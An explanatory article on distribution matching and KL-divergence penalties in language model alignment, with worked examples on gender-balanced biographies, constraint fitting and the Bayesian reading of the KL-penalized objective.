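# Forward KL and distribution matching in language model alignment

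## Language models as distributions and the two directions of KL divergence

Distribution matching is an approach to language model alignment, which means changing a pretrained model so that its outputs fit what people want. The developer first specifies the probability distribution over texts that the aligned model should have, then trains the model to reproduce it. Most alignment work instead trains the model to raise the average score of its texts, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The two approaches are closely related, but they differ in how explicitly the developer specifies a target distribution and in how the distance to it is measured. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, depends on the order of the two distributions.

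### The probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which usually splits into "learn" and "-ing". For any run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these next-token probabilities:

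a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · … · a(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the first token probability 0.2, the second 0.5 and the end-of-text marker 0.1, the two-token text has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. With a prompt, each factor also depends on the prompt, but the calculation is otherwise the same, and most formulas leave the prompt out. The letter a stands for the base model, from which alignment training starts, and π stands for the policy, the model that training changes.

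The next-token probabilities sum to one at every step, so the probabilities of all whole texts also sum to one. Anyone with the model can therefore draw a text token by token, or compute the exact probability of a given text. But there are too many texts to list. The GPT-2 model trained in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10¹¹³ different continuations of 24 tokens. Any quantity defined as a sum over all texts therefore has to be estimated from samples.

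Models that build a text one token at a time have trouble with properties of the whole sequence, such as consistency over long distances. In *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) describe this as a kind of myopia. Most of the properties that matter for alignment are properties of the whole sequence. Whether an answer is correct or a story is offensive depends on the full text, and no single next-token probability expresses it.

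### Rewards and verifiers

A reward is a function r(x) that assigns a number to a whole text, with higher numbers for better texts. When the standard is human judgment, developers usually learn the function from people's choices between texts. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four continuations of a passage, asked them to pick the best, and trained a network to score the chosen continuation above the rest. Zeng and colleagues present as standard a model for pairs, in which a labeler prefers text y to text y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If r(y) exceeds r(y′) by 2, this probability is about 88%.

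A verifier is a check that returns only yes or no, written as b(x) = 1 or 0. It may test whether a program compiles, a final answer matches the known one, or a text contains a given word. It tests its condition exactly, but that condition may be narrower than what the developer wants. A learned reward covers more but is noisier. In four-way comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

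### Maximizing the reward, with and without a penalty

The obvious way to use a reward is to maximize its average over the policy's own texts, E[r(x)] with x drawn from π. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimal policy for this objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the texts that tie for first place. This happens because the average weights each text's reward by the text's probability, so moving probability from any text to a higher-scoring one always raises the average. A more accurate reward or a more thorough search does not prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution to the objective.

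Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, observed this in practice. They wanted GPT-2 to write texts that a classifier would label "very positive". In one comparison run, a text's reward was its probability under GPT-2 if it passed the classifier and zero if it failed. All 10,000 samples from the trained model were the same sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The sentence is fluent and passes the classifier, but a model that can write nothing else is useless. A second run rewarded texts only for passing the classifier. Its samples varied, but they included strings such as "High quality performance high quality performance product".

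Mode collapse and degeneration are separate failures. In mode collapse, a policy concentrates its probability on a few outputs, as in the repeated sentence. In degeneration, the text loses fluency and coherence while the reward rises, as in the garbled strings. Researchers use these terms loosely. Korbak and colleagues write of "distribution collapse", and others of "catastrophic forgetting" when a model loses its original distribution.

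Korbak and colleagues argue that a model's distribution matters even when a user needs only one good output, such as a translation, because the spread of outputs carries information about the model's uncertainty. They add that the single most probable output is often poor, and that some decoding methods improve on it by drawing many outputs and comparing them. They grant that there is a case for caring only about one good output. That view is still reasonable to some extent for questions with one right answer, provided that the model collapses onto the right one.

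The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π || a), with x drawn from π

The KL term, defined in full below, is the average of log(π(x)/a(x)) over texts sampled from the policy, and β > 0 sets its weight. If training makes a text ten times as probable as it was under the base model, its log ratio is log 10 ≈ 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from its reward. A text that the base model would almost never write therefore needs a very high reward to become likely under the policy.

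*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) took this objective from control theory and applied it to pretrained generators of melodies and molecules. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models with rewards learned from people. They write that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and within the range of texts where the learned reward is valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent, which they had not asked labelers to judge. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still gives the same objective for training on human feedback, because a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

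Choosing β is largely trial and error. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the base model, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value. Together with a and r, β defines the target distribution of the penalized objective, which is proportional to a(x) exp(r(x)/β), but training doesn't require writing this distribution down.

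### Forward and reverse KL

For two distributions p and q over the same texts, the KL divergence is

KL(p || q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average runs over whichever distribution comes first.

Take only two outcomes: a generated biography is about a woman or it is not. Let the target p give each outcome probability 0.5, and let the policy π write about women 10% of the time. Then

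KL(p || π) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511

KL(π || p) = 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) ≈ −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368

The gap widens as the policy neglects women further:

| Policy's share of biographies about women | KL(p \|\| π) | KL(π \|\| p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

In the middle column, the neglected outcome always carries the target's weight of 0.5 while its log ratio grows without limit, so the divergence does too. In the right-hand column, the outcome carries the policy's own weight, which shrinks to zero, so the divergence stays bounded even for a policy that never writes about women. This difference causes what the literature calls mass-covering behavior, the tendency of a policy trained on KL(p || π) to cover all of the target.

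Forward KL, KL(p || π), averages over the target p, while reverse KL, KL(π || p), averages over the policy π. The penalty KL(π || a) also averages over the policy, but measures divergence from the base model a rather than from the target.

Papers use these names inconsistently, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the label. Khalifa and colleagues call KL(π || a) a reverse KL, while Zeng and colleagues call the same expression, with the policy first and the default policy second, the "(forward)" KL. In one figure, Khalifa and colleagues also use "forward KL" for the divergence of the target from the base model, which involves no trained policy.

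Minimizing forward KL is equivalent to the familiar maximum-likelihood training, with the target p in place of a dataset. Forward KL equals the cross-entropy −Σₓ p(x) log π(x) minus the entropy of p, and the entropy does not depend on the policy π, so minimizing it means maximizing the average log-probability that π gives to texts from p. The difficulty is getting those texts, because forward KL requires samples from the target, or some correction for not having them, whereas reverse KL requires samples from the policy, which any language model can easily generate.

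### Specify a target, then approximate it

In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) contrast reward maximization with distribution matching, which they describe as a two-step procedure. The developer first specifies the target as an energy-based model, a function P(x) that gives every text a non-negative score. Dividing by the partition function, Z = Σₓ P(x), turns the scores into a distribution p(x) = P(x)/Z. Training then fits the policy to p by minimizing the forward KL.

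A ban on curse words is a simple example. Let b(x) be 1 for clean texts and 0 for the rest, and let P(x) = a(x) b(x). If a fifth of the base model's texts contain curses, Z is 0.8. Texts with curses then get probability zero, and every clean text becomes 1.25 times as probable as before, so the clean texts keep their relative probabilities. But under pure reward maximization with b as the reward, a policy that always produces the same clean sentence also gets the maximum reward.

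A target distribution can also include conditions on the outputs as a whole, for instance that half of them mention a woman. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward computed on one text at a time cannot encode such a condition.

Korbak and colleagues, who treat alignment as Bayesian inference, see the main advantage in separating the choice of target from its approximation. When a model performs poorly, the target may have been wrong, or training may have approximated the right target badly, and an explicit p lets the developer tell which. The developer can also sample from the target at generation time instead of training a model to approximate it, most simply by discarding texts that fail the test and drawing again.

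The approximation step is difficult. P(x) shows how much more probable one text should be than another, but it offers no direct way to sample texts from p. Some targets can't feasibly be learned by any model that writes token by token. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, mention the example of cryptographic filters, which such a model could not feasibly learn to satisfy even though it is easy to check whether a finished text passes.

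### Where the idea came from

Choosing a distribution by its constraints goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose 1957 maximum entropy principle selects the least specific distribution that satisfies given conditions. Khalifa and colleagues present their method as a generalization that selects the distribution closest in KL divergence to the base model among those that satisfy the conditions. Jaynes's principle is the case where the base is uniform. Log-linear models, which have the same exponential form as the maximum entropy solution, were mainstream in language processing before neural networks became popular again.

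A second line of research comes from control theory. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews work by Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint, Ziebart and others that treats choosing good actions as an inference problem. This approach adds a binary variable to each step that indicates whether the step was optimal, which it is with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal weights each action sequence by the exponential of its total reward, so the reward defines a distribution and the best policy is the one that matches it.

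In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) introduced both directions of the divergence to sequence models. Their target distribution was proportional to exp(r/τ), where r measured closeness to a reference output and τ was a temperature. They showed that maximizing reward with an entropy bonus minimizes the KL divergence from the model to this target. They trained in the opposite direction instead, by sampling slightly altered copies of the reference and applying maximum likelihood, which improved speech recognition and translation. Jaques and colleagues objected that the method works only where high-reward samples are easy to make. Such samples are easy to make near a reference translation, but finding them is the central problem in generating new melodies or molecules.

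Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman addressed that problem in two papers in 2019. In the first, they multiplied an autoregressive model by exponential weights on features of the whole sequence, fitted the weights to data, and trained a second autoregressive model on samples from the product. They drew those samples by rejection sampling, which requires a known upper bound on the ratio between target and proposal. In the second, they introduced the distributional policy gradient, a training rule that does not require samples from the target. The term "distributional reinforcement learning" usually refers to unrelated work by Bellemare and colleagues on predicting the full distribution of future rewards. The experiments used strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a fixed pattern. With 500 training strings, Parshakova and colleagues reduced the cross-entropy on test data to about 76%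 of the initial model's. With 20,000 strings, the advantage disappeared because the initial model had already learned the pattern on its own.

Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 in 2020. In their version, the developer sets the target by stating the desired averages directly instead of fitting them to a dataset. For example, the developer could require that every text be about sports and that half of the texts mention a female character.

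## Target distributions built from constraints

Khalifa and colleagues build a target from measurable requirements on the model's outputs. Each requirement pairs a feature φᵢ(x), which assigns a number to every text, with the average μᵢ it must have. A binary feature is 1 for texts with some property and 0 for the rest, so its average is the share of texts with that property. *Debiasing large pretrained language models using distributional control* (Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa, 2021) gives the example of a developer who wants only biographies of scientists, half of them about women. The scientist feature must then average 1, and the woman feature 0.5.

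A pointwise constraint sets the average of a binary feature to 1, so every text must have that feature, because any exception would pull the average below 1. A distributional constraint sets the average of a feature to some other value, and a hybrid specification combines both kinds. Elsahar and colleagues point out that a pointwise constraint does not remove bias, since a model that wrote only about women would have a different bias.

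Many distributions satisfy the same constraints. A model that knows two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, and picks between them at random has exactly 50% women. From the set C of all distributions that satisfy the constraints, Khalifa and colleagues therefore choose the one closest to the base model:

p = the distribution c in C with the smallest KL(c || a)

KL(c || a) is infinite for any c that gives nonzero probability to texts the base model a cannot produce, so the target includes only texts that a can produce. Minimizing KL(a || c) instead would not work when a constraint bans texts that a can produce. Every candidate c must give those texts zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite for all candidates and leaves no way to choose between them.

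### The form of the closest distribution

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes, derives the solution with Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each text's probability to zero gives

log( p(x) / a(x) ) = λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x) + a constant

With λ·φ(x) as shorthand for the sum, the target is

P(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)), p(x) = P(x)/Z

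A positive λᵢ makes texts with a high φᵢ more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Two texts with the same feature values keep the same relative probabilities as in the base model.

The Pythagorean identity shows that this p is the only solution. For every distribution c that satisfies the constraints,

KL(c || a) = KL(c || p) + KL(p || a)

The proof starts by subtracting KL(c || p) from KL(c || a), which leaves the average of log(p(x)/a(x)) over texts from c. That logarithm equals λ·φ(x) − log Z, and since c satisfies the constraints, its average is λ·μ − log Z. The target p satisfies the same constraints, so the average over texts from p is the same, and that average is KL(p || a). Every other candidate c is therefore farther from the base model than p is, by exactly KL(c || p). The name comes from an analogy with right triangles in which KL divergence takes the place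 of squared distance.

*I-Divergence Geometry of Distributions* (Csiszár, 1975) gives a shorter argument for uniqueness alone. A mixture of two distributions that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them, and KL(c || a) is strictly convex in c, so if two different distributions tied for closest to a, their mixture would be closer to a than either.

Khalifa and colleagues take the full theorem from Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*. It assumes that the set of texts is finite, that the base model gives each text positive probability, and that at least one distribution satisfies the constraints. Setting a maximum length makes the set finite. When a constraint is a limit such as "at most half", the solution is still unique, but the identity weakens to an inequality, with KL(c || a) at least as large as the right-hand side. In an exercise by Tulsiani, for example,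 the base gives an outcome probability 0.75, the constraint caps it at 0.5, and the closest distribution gives it exactly 0.5.

### Balancing the biographies

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies and found that only 7.4% of the texts it then wrote were about women. Suppose that the target is 50%, and let φ(x) be 1 for biographies of women. Multiplying their probabilities by exp(λ) gives a share of

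0.074 exp(λ) / (0.074 exp(λ) + 0.926)

This equals one half when exp(λ) = 0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5, so λ ≈ 2.53. The partition function is 0.926 + 0.926 = 1.852. After normalization, each biography of a woman is 6.76 times as probable as before, and every other biography 0.54 times as probable. When constraints fix the shares of classes that don't overlap, Csiszár and Shields show that these factors can be found directly by dividing each class's required share by its current share. Here the factors are 0.5/0.074 and 0.5/0.926.

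The distance from the base model is

KL(p || a) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.926) ≈ 0.955 − 0.308 ≈ 0.65 nats

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. Now take another model with 50% women that draws on only half of the base model's biographies of women, measured by probability. Its divergence from p is 0.5 log 2 ≈ 0.35, so by the Pythagorean identity its distance from the base model is about 0.99 nats.

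The constraint does not change the distribution within each group. If 60% of the base model's biographies of women are about actresses, the same is true of the target's. A developer who also wants to change the mix of women's professions has to add features for profession.

Nothing in the theorem singles out 50% as the right share. Khalifa and colleagues cite a count in which women were the subjects of 18.58% of the biographies on English Wikipedia, well above the model's 7.4%. Matching Wikipedia would take a much smaller change:

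| Required share of women | λ | KL(p \|\| a) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 18.6% | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 2.53 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 4.72 | 2.03 |
| 99% | 7.12 | 2.52 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.60 |

### Pointwise and hybrid constraints

The last row of the table is a pointwise constraint. No finite λ reaches 100%, because exp(λφ(x)) is positive even for texts that the constraint forbids. The theorem's formula therefore includes a factor that rules out any text that has probability zero under every distribution in C.

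When all the constraints are pointwise, the remaining texts are exactly those that pass every test, for which b(x) = 1. Each feature equals 1 on all of them, so the exponential factor is the same for every text and cancels in the division by Z. That leaves

P(x) = a(x) b(x)

This is the base model conditioned on passing the constraint, also called the filtered distribution, and it has no λ to fit. Its partition function Z is the share of the base model's texts that pass, and its KL divergence from the base model is −log Z. The earlier ban on curse words, with Z = 0.8, gives a divergence of 0.22 nats. Requiring the word "amazing", which appears in about one in a thousand GPT-2 texts, gives 6.9 nats.

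In the hybrid example, where every text must be about a scientist and half must be about women, the exact target keeps only texts about scientists and multiplies the weight of those about women by exp(λ). Khalifa and colleagues use the exponential form for both constraints. The theorem guarantees that finite values of λ can approximate the target as closely as desired. The λ for the pointwise constraint grows toward infinity during fitting, and they cap it. Scientists make up about 1.2% of the base model's biographies, and with this constraint alone, λ = 10 raises their share to 99.6%.

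A developer can also add constraints later without going back to the base model, because the distribution closest to the old target, among those that satisfy all the constraints, is also the closest to the base model. The old values of λ may need to change if features are correlated, although Khalifa and colleagues write that they can be reused directly. If women were 20% of the base model's scientists, balancing the scientists would take λ = log 4 ≈ 1.39, whereas balancing all biographies takes 2.53.

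Distributional constraints can also together amount to a pointwise constraint. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues required 40% of biographies to be about science, 40% about art, 10% about business and politics, and 10% about sports. These shares add up to 100%, while the base model's added up to about 42%. If no text could count toward two professions, every text would have to belong to one of the four, and the values of λ would have to grow without limit. But a biography could match more than one of the word lists that defined the professions, for instance if a singer became a politician, so some texts could belong to none of the four.

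### Fitting λ from samples

The shortcut for separate classes doesn't work when features overlap or take more than two values. Khalifa and colleagues then fit λ numerically:

1. Sample N texts x₁, …, x_N from the base model and compute their features.
2. Give each text the weight wⱼ = exp(λ·φ(xⱼ)), which is the ratio P(xⱼ)/a(xⱼ).
3. Estimate the target's averages as the weighted averages Σⱼ wⱼφ(xⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ.
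4. Change λ by gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between these estimates and the required values μ.

The language model runs only in the first step. After that, only the weights change, so trying a new λ is cheap.

Khalifa and colleagues used 20,000 samples to fit λ. At the base rate, roughly 1,480 of them would be about women. The estimated share about women rises from 7.4% at λ = 0 to 17.8% at λ = 1, 37.1% at λ = 2 and 61.6% at λ = 3, so the λ that gives the target of 50% is between 2 and 3.

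The search for λ stopped when the squared distance fell below 0.01, which allows an error of up to 10 percentage points for a single feature. A tighter tolerance would have required very little extra computation. If the search started at λ = 0 and moved in small steps, it would have stopped soon after passing 40%, with λ near 2.1 instead of the 2.53 that gives 50%. The trained model wrote about women 36.7% of the time, so part of its shortfall from 50% could come from the target itself.

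*disco* (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023), an open-source library for these methods, fits λ by minimizing the KL divergence from the ideal target to the current one instead of the squared distance. The gradient of this divergence is the current average minus the required average, so a feature that is too rare gets a larger λ. With a step size of 0.5, the first update in the biography example raises λ from 0 to 0.21. The same step size on the squared distance raises it to only 0.03, because that gradient has an extra factor of 2 × 0.074 × 0.926. For a feature that appears in one text in 10,000, this factor is about 0.0002, so λ barely changes.

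### Why a fixed reward cannot express a share

Suppose a policy earns reward r₁ for each biography of a woman and r₀ for any other biography. If a share s of its biographies are about women, its average reward is s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀. This is linear in s, so it is highest at 100% or 0%, or equal at every share if r₁ = r₀. A more detailed reward can't make 50% the only optimum either. If a policy with 50% women earns the highest possible average, all the biographies it writes must tie for the highest reward, so a policy that writes only the ones about women does just as well.

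A KL penalty removes this obstacle, but only if the developer already knows λ. With φ(x) as the reward, the target of the penalized objective is proportional to a(x) exp(φ(x)/β), which is the 50% target if 1/β = 2.53, or β ≈ 0.40. Korbak and colleagues' theorem about this objective therefore gives an exception to their rule that single-text rewards cannot encode such constraints. The required β also depends on the base model. If 20% of the base model's biographies were about women, the same reward and penalty would raise that share to 76%.

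One way around this is to adjust the reward during training. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) describes an algorithm that does so without first writing down a target. Its loss is the model's KL divergence from the base model plus a term for violated constraints. The constraint multipliers, which play the role of λ, start at zero and change every few iterations.

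In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) also use reinforcement learning to match a chosen distribution over categories of output. They found that standard methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rewards each output separately, concentrate probability on a single mode. Raising the sampling temperature or adding an entropy bonus spread the outputs out again, but both act on tokens and push toward a uniform distribution, so they offer no direct way to target a specific proportion, such as 40% scientists.

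### Impossible, mismeasured and rare requirements

If no distribution satisfies all the constraints, the theorem provides no target, but the fitting procedure may still return one. For example, a developer might ask for 55% of biographies to be about women and 55% about men, when no text counts as both. The search can settle on 50% each, with a squared distance of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is within Khalifa and colleagues' tolerance. At 60% each, the smallest possible squared distance is 0.02, which is above the tolerance, so the search never finishes. With the gradient in disco, both values of λ would keep rising. In either case, the developer can detect the problem by comparing each fitted average with its required value.

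A badly measured feature does more damage, because the fit looks perfect. Suppose a classifier recognizes 80% of the biographies of women and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Only 7.4% of the base model's biographies are about women, so the classifier flags 10.6% of all texts, and only 56% of those are about women. The target raises the flagged share to 50% but leaves the proportion of women's biographies among flagged texts at 56%, so only 29% of all its biographies are about women. To reach a true 50%, the developer would have to require that 89% be flagged. False alarms make up a larger share of the flagged texts when the property is rarer.

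Khalifa and colleagues detected women by the share of a text's pronouns that were female. One of their generated biographies introduces an "american actress" and then calls her "he", so this rule would count it as being about a man. For real-valued features, an average is also harder to interpret. Kruszewski and colleagues set four personality scores of a chatbot to an average of 0.8. Texts could meet this target by all scoring 0.8 or by having a mixture of high and low scores. When asked for the best advice it had ever received, the tuned chatbot replied, "Human beings do not belong to a single continent," which the classifier scored 0.86 for extraversion.

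Rare features make λ uncertain. The word "Wikileaks" appears in about 8 of every 100,000 GPT-2 texts. A sample of 20,000 contains 1.6 such texts on average, and about one sample in five contains none. In a sample with none, the estimated share is zero whatever λ is. If a developer wants half of the texts to contain the word, a sample with one example gives a fitted λ of 9.9, and the true share under the resulting target is 62%. With three examples, λ is 8.8 and the share is 35%.

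Hybrid constraints have the same problem, and each feature's base rate alone understates it. Of 20,000 sampled biographies, about 240 are about scientists, and if 7.4% of those are about women, the λ for gender depends on about 18 texts. A larger sample helps. So does sampling from a model that produces the feature more often and correcting the weights, though this correction introduces its own errors. A purely pointwise constraint has no λ to estimate, but if the feature is rare, the target is still hard to sample from.

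### Constraints that should hold for every prompt

The targets so far have been for models that generate text without a prompt. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar et al., 2021) extends pointwise constraints to prompted models by giving each prompt c its own target, proportional to a(x | c) b(x, c), with its own partition function Z. In one task, translations had to write numbers as digits, such as "2" for "two". In another, summaries had to name at least four entities, such as people or places, all of which had to appear in the source document. A pointwise constraint on every text also applies to every prompt, but some prompts may make it impossible to satisfy. If a document names only three entities, no summary of it can meet the second constraint, so that prompt has Z = 0 and no target.

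Distributional constraints are harder to extend. Kruszewski and colleagues use a(x | c) exp(λ·φ(x, c)) with the same λ for every prompt, and fit λ so that the constraint holds on average over a collection of prompts. Suppose the constraint is that 50% of characters are women, and that half of the prompts ask for a story about a nurse and half for a story about an engineer. If the base model makes the nurse a woman 90% of the time and the engineer a woman 10% of the time, the average is already 50%, so λ is 0 and the target is the base model with its stereotypes unchanged. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If three quarters of users asked about nurses, 70% of the characters would be women.

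Balancing each prompt separately requires λ ≈ −2.20 for nurses and +2.20 for engineers, and gives each target distribution a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from the original model. This requires fitting λ separately for every prompt and finding some way to choose it for prompts outside the collection.

The measurement can at least be made per prompt. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets target shares for each occupation, estimates the model's shares from 100 outputs per occupation, and averages the absolute errors. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel, so the nurse and engineer example would have an error of 40 percentage points instead of zero. But with only 100 outputs each, even a perfectly balanced model would show an average error of about 4 points by chance.

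Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, address the same weakness in supervised fine-tuning, where a model can also satisfy constraints on averages despite large differences between inputs or users. They impose a constraint on each training example and let the training procedure loosen those that are too strict, subject to a penalty that the developer sets. In tests on small language models, with constraints on safety, function calling and length, this reduced the worst violations while largely preserving performance.

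## The target implied by reward maximization with a KL penalty

The penalized objective, J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π || a), implies a target distribution even if the developer never writes one down. Korbak and colleagues showed that maximizing J(π) is the same problem as minimizing the reverse KL between the policy and the base model reweighted by exp(r/β).

### The equivalence

The reward-tilted distribution is

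P(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β), p(x) = P(x)/Z

The partition function Z is finite as long as the reward has an upper limit. With every average taken over texts from the policy π, the reverse KL expands as follows:

KL(π || p) = E[log π(x) − log p(x)]

= E[log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β + log Z]

= KL(π || a) − E[r(x)]/β + log Z

= log Z − J(π)/β

The second line substitutes the formula for p. The third collects the first two terms into KL(π || a) and takes log Z out of the average, since it is the same for every text. The last line uses the definition of J(π). Rearranging gives

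J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || p)

The first term does not depend on the policy, so a policy with a higher J always has a smaller reverse KL to p, and only p reaches the maximum, β log Z. This ranking also holds within any restricted set of policies, so if a network cannot represent p, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL to p.

Take three texts with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Then log Z ≈ 0.77, and in every row below the last two columns add up to that number:

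| Policy | Average reward | KL(π \|\| a) | J(π) | KL(π \|\| p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Always the third text | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.07 |
| Reward-tilted distribution (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0 |

An ordinary policy-gradient step on the penalized reward is also a gradient descent step on KL(π || p). The penalized reward, r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)), changes as the policy changes, which would generally add a term to the gradient. Here that term is proportional to the average gradient of log π(x) over texts sampled from the policy, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

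Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it, and the result was already known in control theory. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents, where x is a whole trajectory of states instead of a single text.

The theorem applies only when the penalty is part of the objective, so it does not cover all training on verifiable rewards, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out. It also describes the optimum, which a training run may never reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy is a chosen distance from the base model. But many distributions lie at that distance, so a policy that stops there may not be close to p.

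### How the choice of target differs

Distribution matching and KL-penalized training both fit a policy to a target distribution. But under a KL penalty, the target follows from the reward and β, and training minimizes the reverse KL instead of the forward KL. Korbak and colleagues call such a target "emergent" and describe its form as restrictive.

Any p that gives positive probability to the same texts as the reference distribution a is the reward-tilted distribution for the reward r(x) = β log(p(x)/a(x)), so a developer who has already chosen p can work back to a reward. The target is restricted mainly because developers usually take the reward from labelers or a verifier and accept the target that results.

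That target can be far from what they want. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine it through the ratio between two texts x and y, from which Z cancels:

log( p(x)/p(y) ) = log( a(x)/a(y) ) + ( r(x) − r(y) )/β

Suppose two texts are equally probable under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.1, the higher-reward text is 2.7 times as probable under the target. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it is about 10⁴³ times as probable. This target is already collapsed before training starts, so perfect optimization would produce a collapsed model.

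If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and β has no effect on the ratio. If the base model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, it stays 15 times as probable, however weak the penalty. When one text has the higher reward and the other has the higher base probability, β determines which is more probable under the target. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, two outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and base log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. They are equally probable under the target at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13, and the output with the higher reward is more probable only when β is below that value.

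GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose a target distribution and derive a reward from it. From the outputs above a chosen quality threshold, they pick one, z, that the base model often produces. They then replace the reward of every other output x above the threshold with r(z) + β log(a(z)/a(x)). The added term cancels the differences in base-model probability, so all outputs above the threshold are equally probable under the target.

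Reversing the penalty to KL(a || π) does not turn reinforcement learning into forward-KL matching. The optimal policy becomes β a(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-text example, this policy assigns the texts probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

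### The base model as a prior

The formula for p has the form of Bayes' theorem, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence.

If a text x has probability q(x) of being judged inoffensive, r(x) = log q(x), and β = 1, then p(x) is proportional to a(x) q(x), which is exactly the base model conditioned on a verdict of "inoffensive". This conditioning triples the probability of a text with q = 0.9 relative to that of a text with q = 0.3. Z is the probability that a random text from the base model gets this verdict, and J(π) = log Z − KL(π || p) cannot exceed log Z. Statisticians call J(π) an evidence lower bound, and they call fitting a distribution by maximizing such a bound variational inference.

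On this reading, the penalty does more than keep training stable. It is the only part of the objective that refers to the base model, so it supplies the prior. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the divergence, more than the reward, accounts for the method's success. Reward maximization degenerates without a divergence, while Khalifa and colleagues' method works well by minimizing a divergence without maximizing a reward. The evidence for this argument comes mostly from open-ended writing, where a single repeated sentence is useless. Some researchers now argue that the penalty is too conservative for long reasoning problems with checkable answers and should be dropped there.

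For most rewards, the Bayesian interpretation is less exact. The likelihood exp(r(x)) is a probability only if r(x) is never positive. Subtracting a constant from every reward can ensure this without changing p, but the supposed probability then depends on an arbitrary constant. A reward learned from pairwise comparisons still determines the likelihood ratios. Under the standard preference model, exp(r(x) − r(y)) is the odds that a labeler prefers x to y, so with β = 1, the target ratio p(x)/p(y) is the base model's ratio multiplied by those odds.

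Other values of β amount to counting the same evidence more or less than once. With β = 0.5, the inoffensiveness example uses q(x)², as if two independent judges had both approved the text. With β = 0.1, a labeler's 88% preference, or odds of about 7.4 to 1, is raised to the tenth power and becomes a factor of nearly 500 million. Bayes' theorem doesn't justify that factor, because no one has observed ten independent judgments. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing β.

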